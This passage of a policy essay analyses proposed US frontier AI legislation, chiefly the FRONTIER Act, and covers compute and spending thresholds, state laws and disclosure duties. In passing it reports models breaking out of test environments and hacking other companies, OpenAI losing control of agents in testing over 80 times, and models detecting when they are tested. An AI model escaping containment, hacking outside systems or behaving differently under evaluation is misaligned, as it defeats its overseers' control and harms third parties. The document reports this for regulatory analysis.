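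Some entrepreneurs fear that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. Responding to Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that developers with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out, Freedom Bunker reported. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

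An exemption addresses the cost of compliance but not Le Pogam's worry about who writes the rules. That worry applies at least as much to the Accord, because six large companies will meet to set the standards without a public comment period or a vote. Le Pogam makes a better point when he says that Amodei spends pages on keeping AI under control and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. That point is hard to dismiss after the Fable 5 episode in June, when the Commerce Department in effect shut down a product without publishing a reason. But it is a reason to write limits on the government into a statute, and the June order shows that officials can act abruptly without a new law.

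### The case for law

A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and only for as long as they choose. Few companies train frontier models, and most of the best-known ones have signed the Accord, as its defenders can fairly point out. But each signatory still has to worry that the others will do less than they promised.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its own rules now require it to wait 14 days before using that model in research on its successors, though safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait at least four times as long. This is probably because a company can accept a long wait only if its competitors have to wait too.

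Several developers now ask for binding rules. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded to Trump's executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). In a November essay, Amodei added proposals for risk assessments before training, a government power to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes his plan as more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

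The developers may be sincere, but they have an obvious interest in shaping a law they expect anyway. In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers and called the bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Legislators can use a company's evidence about what is feasible without accepting its view of how strict the rules should be.

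Antitrust law gives companies another reason to prefer a statute. Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel, but they would not need such an agreement if Congress set the pace.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and that developers are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security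 clearances to replace a government review.

Voluntary promises have some legal force because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, but a company can avoid this by promising less. A statutory duty would apply regardless of what the company promised.

A statute can also be too weak to change much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Truthout, doubts that anything will address the risks unless it changes the incentives companies face when testing models and fixing problems. A law that required companies to publish a safety framework, but set a trivial fine and had nobody check it, would repeat the main fault of the 2023 commitments.

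### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

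The main proposals at the beginning of December were:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) misdates it to June, the month of the earlier discussion draft, but reports that it had gained 11 cosponsors by mid-November.
- Trahan's revision of that bill, a summary dated 19 November. It would let states keep stricter laws, and its text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
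- The SAFE AI Act of Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, an outline released on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties, and would also let states go further.
- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, a separate proposal with the same name. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included it in a policy framework in July, and it would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.
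- The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require an NSA review before release and is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.
- Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described on 5 November as an early, private draft.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, which they unveiled on 23 September. The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, as Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported.
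- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

There are also older and less certain efforts. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for mandatory testing run by the Department of Energy. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

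Sanders and Casar want to prohibit a kind of AI, while the others want to supervise its developers. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process was running. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better."

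The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is plausible because the criteria that Crowell & Moring list include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation, and current models have shown some of both.

Public opinion favours AI regulation in general. An Annenberg survey earlier in 2026 found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November, but the question combined the two subjects, which makes the result weaker evidence of a mandate for frontier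 rules. Landes notes that the local ballot measures on data centres were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

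A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable, and names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have pushed for action on AI. The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which on the current count means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard unless supporters weaken the rules. He sees better chances for narrow measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

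Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act by the end of November, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. House Democrats could pass her version on their own in January, but they would need Republicans like him to override a veto.

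## Which models and which companies should be covered?

Whether the FRONTIER Act will leave start-ups alone, as Representative Franklin promises, depends on how the bill defines a frontier developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers care about whether a model could help kill 50 people, but nobody can measure that directly, so they need a proxy. The candidates are training compute, results on tests of dangerous capabilities, company size, and combinations of these.

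### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives uses compute to decide who is covered at all, and money to decide how heavy the duties are. It has three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other substantial modification.
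- A **large frontier developer** also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, counting its affiliates.
- A **very large frontier developer** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, again with affiliates.

Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed assessor.

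Revenue here means all revenue, including sales that have nothing to do with AI. A conglomerate that makes phones or runs supermarkets would pass the revenue tests easily, so its AI spending would decide its tier. A research company with investors but no product could spend $15 billion on a frontier model and stay in the lowest tier because its revenue is below $50 million. That is hard to justify, since a company that keeps a powerful model in-house for years needs a safety framework as much as one that sells access. The June discussion draft was worse because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all.

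Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California, New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 threshold but set the heavier tier at $500 million in revenue, with no spending test. The two approaches cover different companies. A developer with $200 million in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending would be "large" under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A developer with $1 billion in revenue and only $800 million in AI spending over three years would be large in California but not under the bill. Companies like the second would have fewer duties if the federal bill displaced the state laws.

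Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a single tier, covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also pass one of two size tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of the bill's, but the company must also be large. The spending threshold would bring in well-funded laboratories that have no product. The size requirement would exempt nearly all of Anthropic's smaller competitors, which would spare them compliance costs and makes the proposal politically easier for Anthropic to make.

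### The case for training compute

The original argument for a compute threshold was practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* pointed out that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define and measure, and the most compute-intensive models cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is low.

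When a regulator learns about a new model also matters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes why the years of ever-larger pre-training runs suited regulators. Big runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which a government could track, and "scaling laws" (statistical relationships between a run's inputs and the resulting model's performance) made the results roughly predictable. A regulator could therefore know that a more capable model was coming before it existed, which isn't possible with a capability test.

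### Why compute is a weakening signal

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) traces the trouble with training-compute thresholds to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering, rather than building a much bigger version of GPT-4 as many people had expected. The model did better the longer it was allowed to work. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

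The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, which early discussions of compute thresholds treated as negligible. It still does not count the compute a model uses when answering questions, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime attaches an obligation to that compute. It is difficult to see how a definition could do so, because the same model may spend a second on one customer's question and several hours on another's.

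A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run of its own. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of other models, expanding a trained model into a bigger one, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs. Another technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the legislature removed the clause in March 2026 to match California. The FRONTIER Act's definitions have no such clause either. The Act mentions models trained on another model's outputs only in its emergency powers, under which an order against the first model extends to models that later copy it.

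A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers learn to reach the same capability with a third of the compute each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today, the bill's threshold, would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, or about a tenth of the threshold. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the same model would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations after two years, still far below the threshold. At the threefold rate, Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 would last roughly two years longer than the bill's before it had the same problem.

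*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes this further with a theoretical model of diminishing returns. If each extra unit of compute yields less improvement, the advantage of very large models shrinks, and developers with modest budgets eventually come close to the frontier. This projection could be wrong, especially if new training methods increase the returns to scale again. If it is right, a rule aimed at the largest training runs will miss a growing share of the models that matter.

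### Too many models above the line, too

Critics also complain that the threshold will soon cover too many models. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. She cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a range of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, and says its central estimates are probably too low because the underlying database leaves models out.

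Part of this complaint confuses two meanings of "frontier". If the term means the best few models of the year, a fixed threshold will become outdated. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't become safer because twenty rivals can do the same. If training keeps getting more efficient, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should be considerably more capable than Grok 3. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to give the regulator more staff. It would be a reason to raise the threshold only if testing showed that models at this level pose little catastrophic risk, or if defences against them had improved. The bill's duties also fall mostly on companies rather than on individual models, and a hundred models might come from a couple of dozen developers.

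An alternative is to raise the threshold as the largest models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would capture a roughly stable number of models each year, about 15, though the uncertainty is wide. That stability would help a regulator plan. But older models would no longer be covered once the threshold rose above them, regardless of how dangerous they were.

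### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change cannot take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

This fits badly with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds, since they reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. An official who concluded in 2028 that the right threshold was 2 × 10^25 operations could publish that conclusion but could not lower the threshold to that level until Congress passed another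 law.

The restriction assures companies outside the law today that an agency won't bring them under it tomorrow, and it lets the sponsors tell other Republicans that the regulator cannot expand its own jurisdiction. Those are real advantages for a bill that needs votes from both parties. But Arnold and Bernardo's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* treats regular updating by a capable body as a critical part of any such definition, and a power only to narrow coverage is a poor substitute. Congress could limit the risk of overreach in other ways, such as setting a floor of 10^25 operations or requiring the Under Secretary to publish test results showing that models below the current threshold are dangerous before lowering it.

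### Who checks the arithmetic?

To apply a compute threshold, somebody has to decide which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases where this is unclear. Developers often use one model to write training data for the next, so should the compute spent writing that data count? Training runs regularly fail and restart from an earlier point, so does the lost work count, or count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, every use of it might be training. The FRONTIER Act does not resolve any of these cases. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method and only two public sets of guidelines, the first of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large technology companies. A developer near the threshold could therefore choose whichever method keeps it below.

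Outsiders would struggle to catch a company that underreports its compute. CSET considered compute relatively easy to verify, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no government has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its runs. According to the paper, the Biden order showed that compute reporting is administratively possible. However, nobody has tested such reporting against a company that is trying to cheat. This hardly matters yet for the leading developers, because their training runs are so large that no reasonable method of counting would put them under 10^26 operations. The doubtful cases will be smaller companies, which have the most to gain from avoiding coverage.

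Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms and make a more modest claim. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the thresholds imperfect but among the best options for finding models that deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* keeps them as a "useful pre-screen". Compute seems to work reasonably well for deciding which developers to examine first, but it works badly as the only test for who is covered, which is how the FRONTIER Act uses it. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill.

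### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to cover any model that can do dangerous things. A developer, a government body such as CAISI, or a private evaluator gives the model tasks related to hacking or biological weapons and measures how well it does. Maldonado favours this approach because a law based only on compute can put models with identical abilities under different rules. She wants Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. The classified cyber benchmark under the June executive order is a narrow version of this approach.

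The main weakness of using test results to decide which models are covered is that the results arrive late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A test on the finished model comes too late to trigger a duty to assess the risks before training or protect the weights during it. Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. A model may succeed with good tools and hours of computing time at a task it failed with neither, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

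If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company also has a reason not to look. Much of what society knows about these risks currently comes from developers' own research, so a rule that discouraged that research could leave everyone worse informed than having no rule.

A sensible fix is to use compute or spending to determine which companies must test their models, and the test results to determine whether heavier duties apply. A company could not then escape those duties by staying ignorant of what its models can do. Anthropic leaves room for something like this, saying that a capability threshold may become appropriate as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly oppose capability triggers, but allow that one might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if legislators write it cautiously.

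### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer's spending. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. That threshold is much higher than the one for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which is $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and it does not represent government policy.

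Proposals to regulate AI developers rather than individual models draw on the way American law treats banks. Regulators approve individual drugs because a drug changes little once it leaves the factory, whereas they supervise the whole bank because its products change constantly and one failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. On this view, AI development is more like banking because developers alter their models all the time. It is often unclear when a modified model has become a new one, and a law that regulates the company does not have to settle that question.

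In my reading of the evidence, the better argument concerns risks that do not come from any one model, and a legislator would agree.

A rule based on the properties of individual models would miss several risks. A thief might steal an algorithm that lets a foreign rival build powerful models of its own. A disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for dangerous behaviour. Dozens of small models, each far below any compute threshold, might work together on a task that none could manage alone.

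Spending is also easier to check than compute. Companies already keep accounts, auditors know how to examine them, and a budget exists before a training run begins. The FRONTIER Act counts AI spending however a company books it for accounting or tax purposes, so a company can't avoid coverage by relabelling costs. Companies could still dispute which costs are "attributable" to AI development, for instance when they build a data centre partly for their own training and partly to rent out.

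One of the objections Ball and Ramakrishnan answer is that a developer could split its spending among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have long used legal doctrines that treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. This reply is convincing for the largest developers.

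The other objection is that a small company might build something dangerous. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they write, supervision of the biggest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they do not have "any very good answer" for the rest. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They recommend spending heavily on defences for critical infrastructure. A spending threshold therefore identifies the leading companies but can miss others whose models could cause a catastrophe, and it will miss more of them as training gets cheaper.

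The FRONTIER Act borrows from this approach, since its upper tiers depend on company size and its safety frameworks must cover internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. The bill's weakness is that a developer must meet all the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of several thresholds, any one of which would bring a developer in, including separate ones for particular dangers, such as biological ones. A bill built that way would cover a company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, spent above a set amount, or produced a model that failed a government test.

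### Three invented developers

Suppose that three companies are working on AI in the same year.

**Alder** trained a general-purpose model from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it earned $9 billion and spent $20 billion on AI. Last year alone it earned $5 billion from AI and spent $9 billion on research and development. Its model is very good at hacking.

**Birch** is an efficient laboratory with rich investors. It trained its best model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model hacks as well as Alder's. Birch earned $30 million over three years and spent $2.5 billion on AI, including $1.2 billion on research and development last year.

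**Cedar** has twelve employees. It downloaded an open-weight model that another firm had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then used 10^23 more to fine-tune it on virology. Cedar earned $5 million over three years and spent $20 million. Its model gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Not covered | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
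| State laws' large tier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Capability test | Covered | Covered, if the test includes hacking | Covered, if the test includes biology and someone runs it |

Every test covers Alder, so the choice of test matters little for the best-known developers. Birch shows the problem with relying on a compute threshold that nobody can lower. Even if it trained its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would enter only the bill's lowest tier, because its revenue is under $50 million. Cedar may be the most dangerous of the three, and only a capability test clearly covers it.

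### Where the bill's text is unclear

Whether the FRONTIER Act covers Cedar depends on whose compute counts. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this means all the compute used to train the model, Cedar's model is a frontier model, at just over 2 × 10^26 operations. If "the developer" means Cedar, only Cedar's own 10^23 operations count, a thousandth of the threshold. The definition of a frontier developer adds to the doubt, because it requires a company to have "trained" a frontier model using enough compute, and Cedar did only a small final part of the training. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office does not specify whose compute counts either.

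Both readings have bad consequences. Under the broad reading, a student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model over a weekend would have to file a transparency report with the government before sharing it, with a possible penalty of up to $1 million a day. Under the narrow reading, nobody has to assess the change that made Cedar's model dangerous, because the original developer didn't make the change and the law doesn't cover Cedar. Congress could settle the matter by covering a company that modifies someone else's model only when it adds more than a stated share of the original compute, or when the modified model fails a capability test.

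Other problems look like drafting errors:

- The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. But the definition of a frontier model uses the same phrase for a kind of training, and releasing weights uses no training compute.
- An "affiliate" is a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly, which is the commonest arrangement. A wealthy parent's revenue and spending might then not count towards its subsidiary's tier.
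- Several provisions refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. The letters match by position, since l is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, so a court could probably work out the meaning.

The affiliate problem matters most because a company could exploit it just by arranging its ownership. All three problems are easy to fix before a committee vote.

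### Foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that meets the compute test, with no exemption for foreign companies. A Chinese developer that sells access to Americans would therefore be covered on paper, like OpenAI. A foreign company with no American customers or business probably would not be. State laws and Anthropic's proposal also rely on compute and company finances, which are hard to check when the training records and accounts are in another country. A developer with no American office or assets could ignore a fine.

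Capability testing has an advantage when a foreign company publishes its weights, because an American laboratory can download the model and test it without anyone's cooperation, as CAISI already does. The government can then warn hospitals and software companies about what the model can do, even if it has no practical way to punish the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would be the least useful against a secretive foreign company, because it depends entirely on financial figures that the company may never disclose.

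### Open-weight models

None of these tests exempts a developer for publishing its model's weights. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as deployment and gives it as an example of a change that can require a new transparency report. But the duties stay with the original developer, even after others have copied and altered the model.

An emergency order against a model extends to modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them independently would seem to be outside it, even though the order formally covers the model on their computer.

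Tighter rules would meet strong resistance. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* cites an Axios report that American officials had considered measures that could restrict companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations have since signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, which Amodei denied, describing open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. That distinction is hard to draw with a compute threshold, which treats harmless and dangerous models of the same size identically. Drawing it requires someone to test the model before its developer releases the weights.

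## What safety measures should developers have to adopt and publish?

California, New York and Illinois set out developers' duties in nearly the same words, and the FRONTIER Act copies much of their language. A large developer must write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. None of the three states decides how much risk is too much or which precautions are good enough.

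### The three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

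New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

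The table draws on the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
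| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Can an agency add detail by rule? | Not for frameworks | Yes, the Department of Financial Services | No explicit power |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

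These sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. The penalties for breaking the publication and reporting duties also apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act fixes this by making every frontier developer liable.

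The state definitions of catastrophic risk leave out most help with hacking. They list expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they include cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. They don't cover a model that helps a criminal break into a power grid. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without publishing anything about the kind of ability that led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list.

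### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 was in force during 2026, so the evidence on enforcement comes from California. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

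On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

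The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although that law's penalties are much larger. The state may still argue that OpenAI broke other statutes, because unfair competition law covers unlawful practices. SB 53 is poorly suited to penalising the hack because it does not generally require developers to keep an experimental model inside its test environment. It penalises large developers for failing to publish or report, for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for breaking their own frameworks. Unless OpenAI's framework promised the precautions that failed, their failure alone would not have broken SB 53.

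OpenAI now wants California to fill part of this gap. After the hack, it asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as getting past another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. Both measures would require developers to take precautions, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe the ones they have chosen.

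### The framework and the transparency report

A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will handle catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, and a transparency report records what the developer did about that risk for one model. An outsider with both can check whether the developer followed its own procedure.

Suppose a framework requires the developer to test each new model on virology problems and to treat the model as dangerous if it outscores trained laboratory staff. The staff's score is the risk threshold. When a model crosses it, the framework might require filters on biology questions, followed by a test in which outside experts try to get past them. Senior managers would then review the results and decide whether to release the model, and whether the company's own researchers may use it in the meantime. The transparency report would give the scores, describe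 the filters and explain how far outsiders were involved.

California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provided information that was consistent and sufficient to protect the public.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires in each document

A large developer would have to publish its framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of becoming large if that is later. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the framework must include information on how the developer:

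- uses widely accepted standards and best practices for reducing risk;
- sets risk thresholds and assesses each model against them;
- reviews the results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally;
- has third parties assess the risk that a model will cross a threshold, and how well the mitigations work;
- protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer;
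- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- organises its internal governance so that staff carry out the framework;
- reviews and updates the framework.

The state laws require a developer to describe how it applies mitigations when an assessment finds a risk, but the bill has no equivalent item. The drafters probably left out a line by mistake, since the bill's item on release decisions refers to "such mitigation" and the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The requirement is worth adding because thresholds and tests protect people only if the developer acts on the results.

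The bill also differs from the state laws on internal use. The states require a framework to cover how developers manage risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The bill's list mentions internal use only in connection with the decision to allow it, although large developers would separately have to send the government regular summaries of these risks. The bill is stricter in one respect, because the states require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and the bill drops that qualifier.

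The developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It also covers each assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of third parties and any other steps the developer took under its framework. The report must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies. If a developer first releases a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and delay publication until a wider release.

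The bill nominally requires the full report from every frontier developer, while the state laws require the risk sections only from large ones. But the bill requires details of assessments conducted under a framework, which developers in its lowest tier don't need to have. Their reports could lawfully contain little beyond the basic facts.

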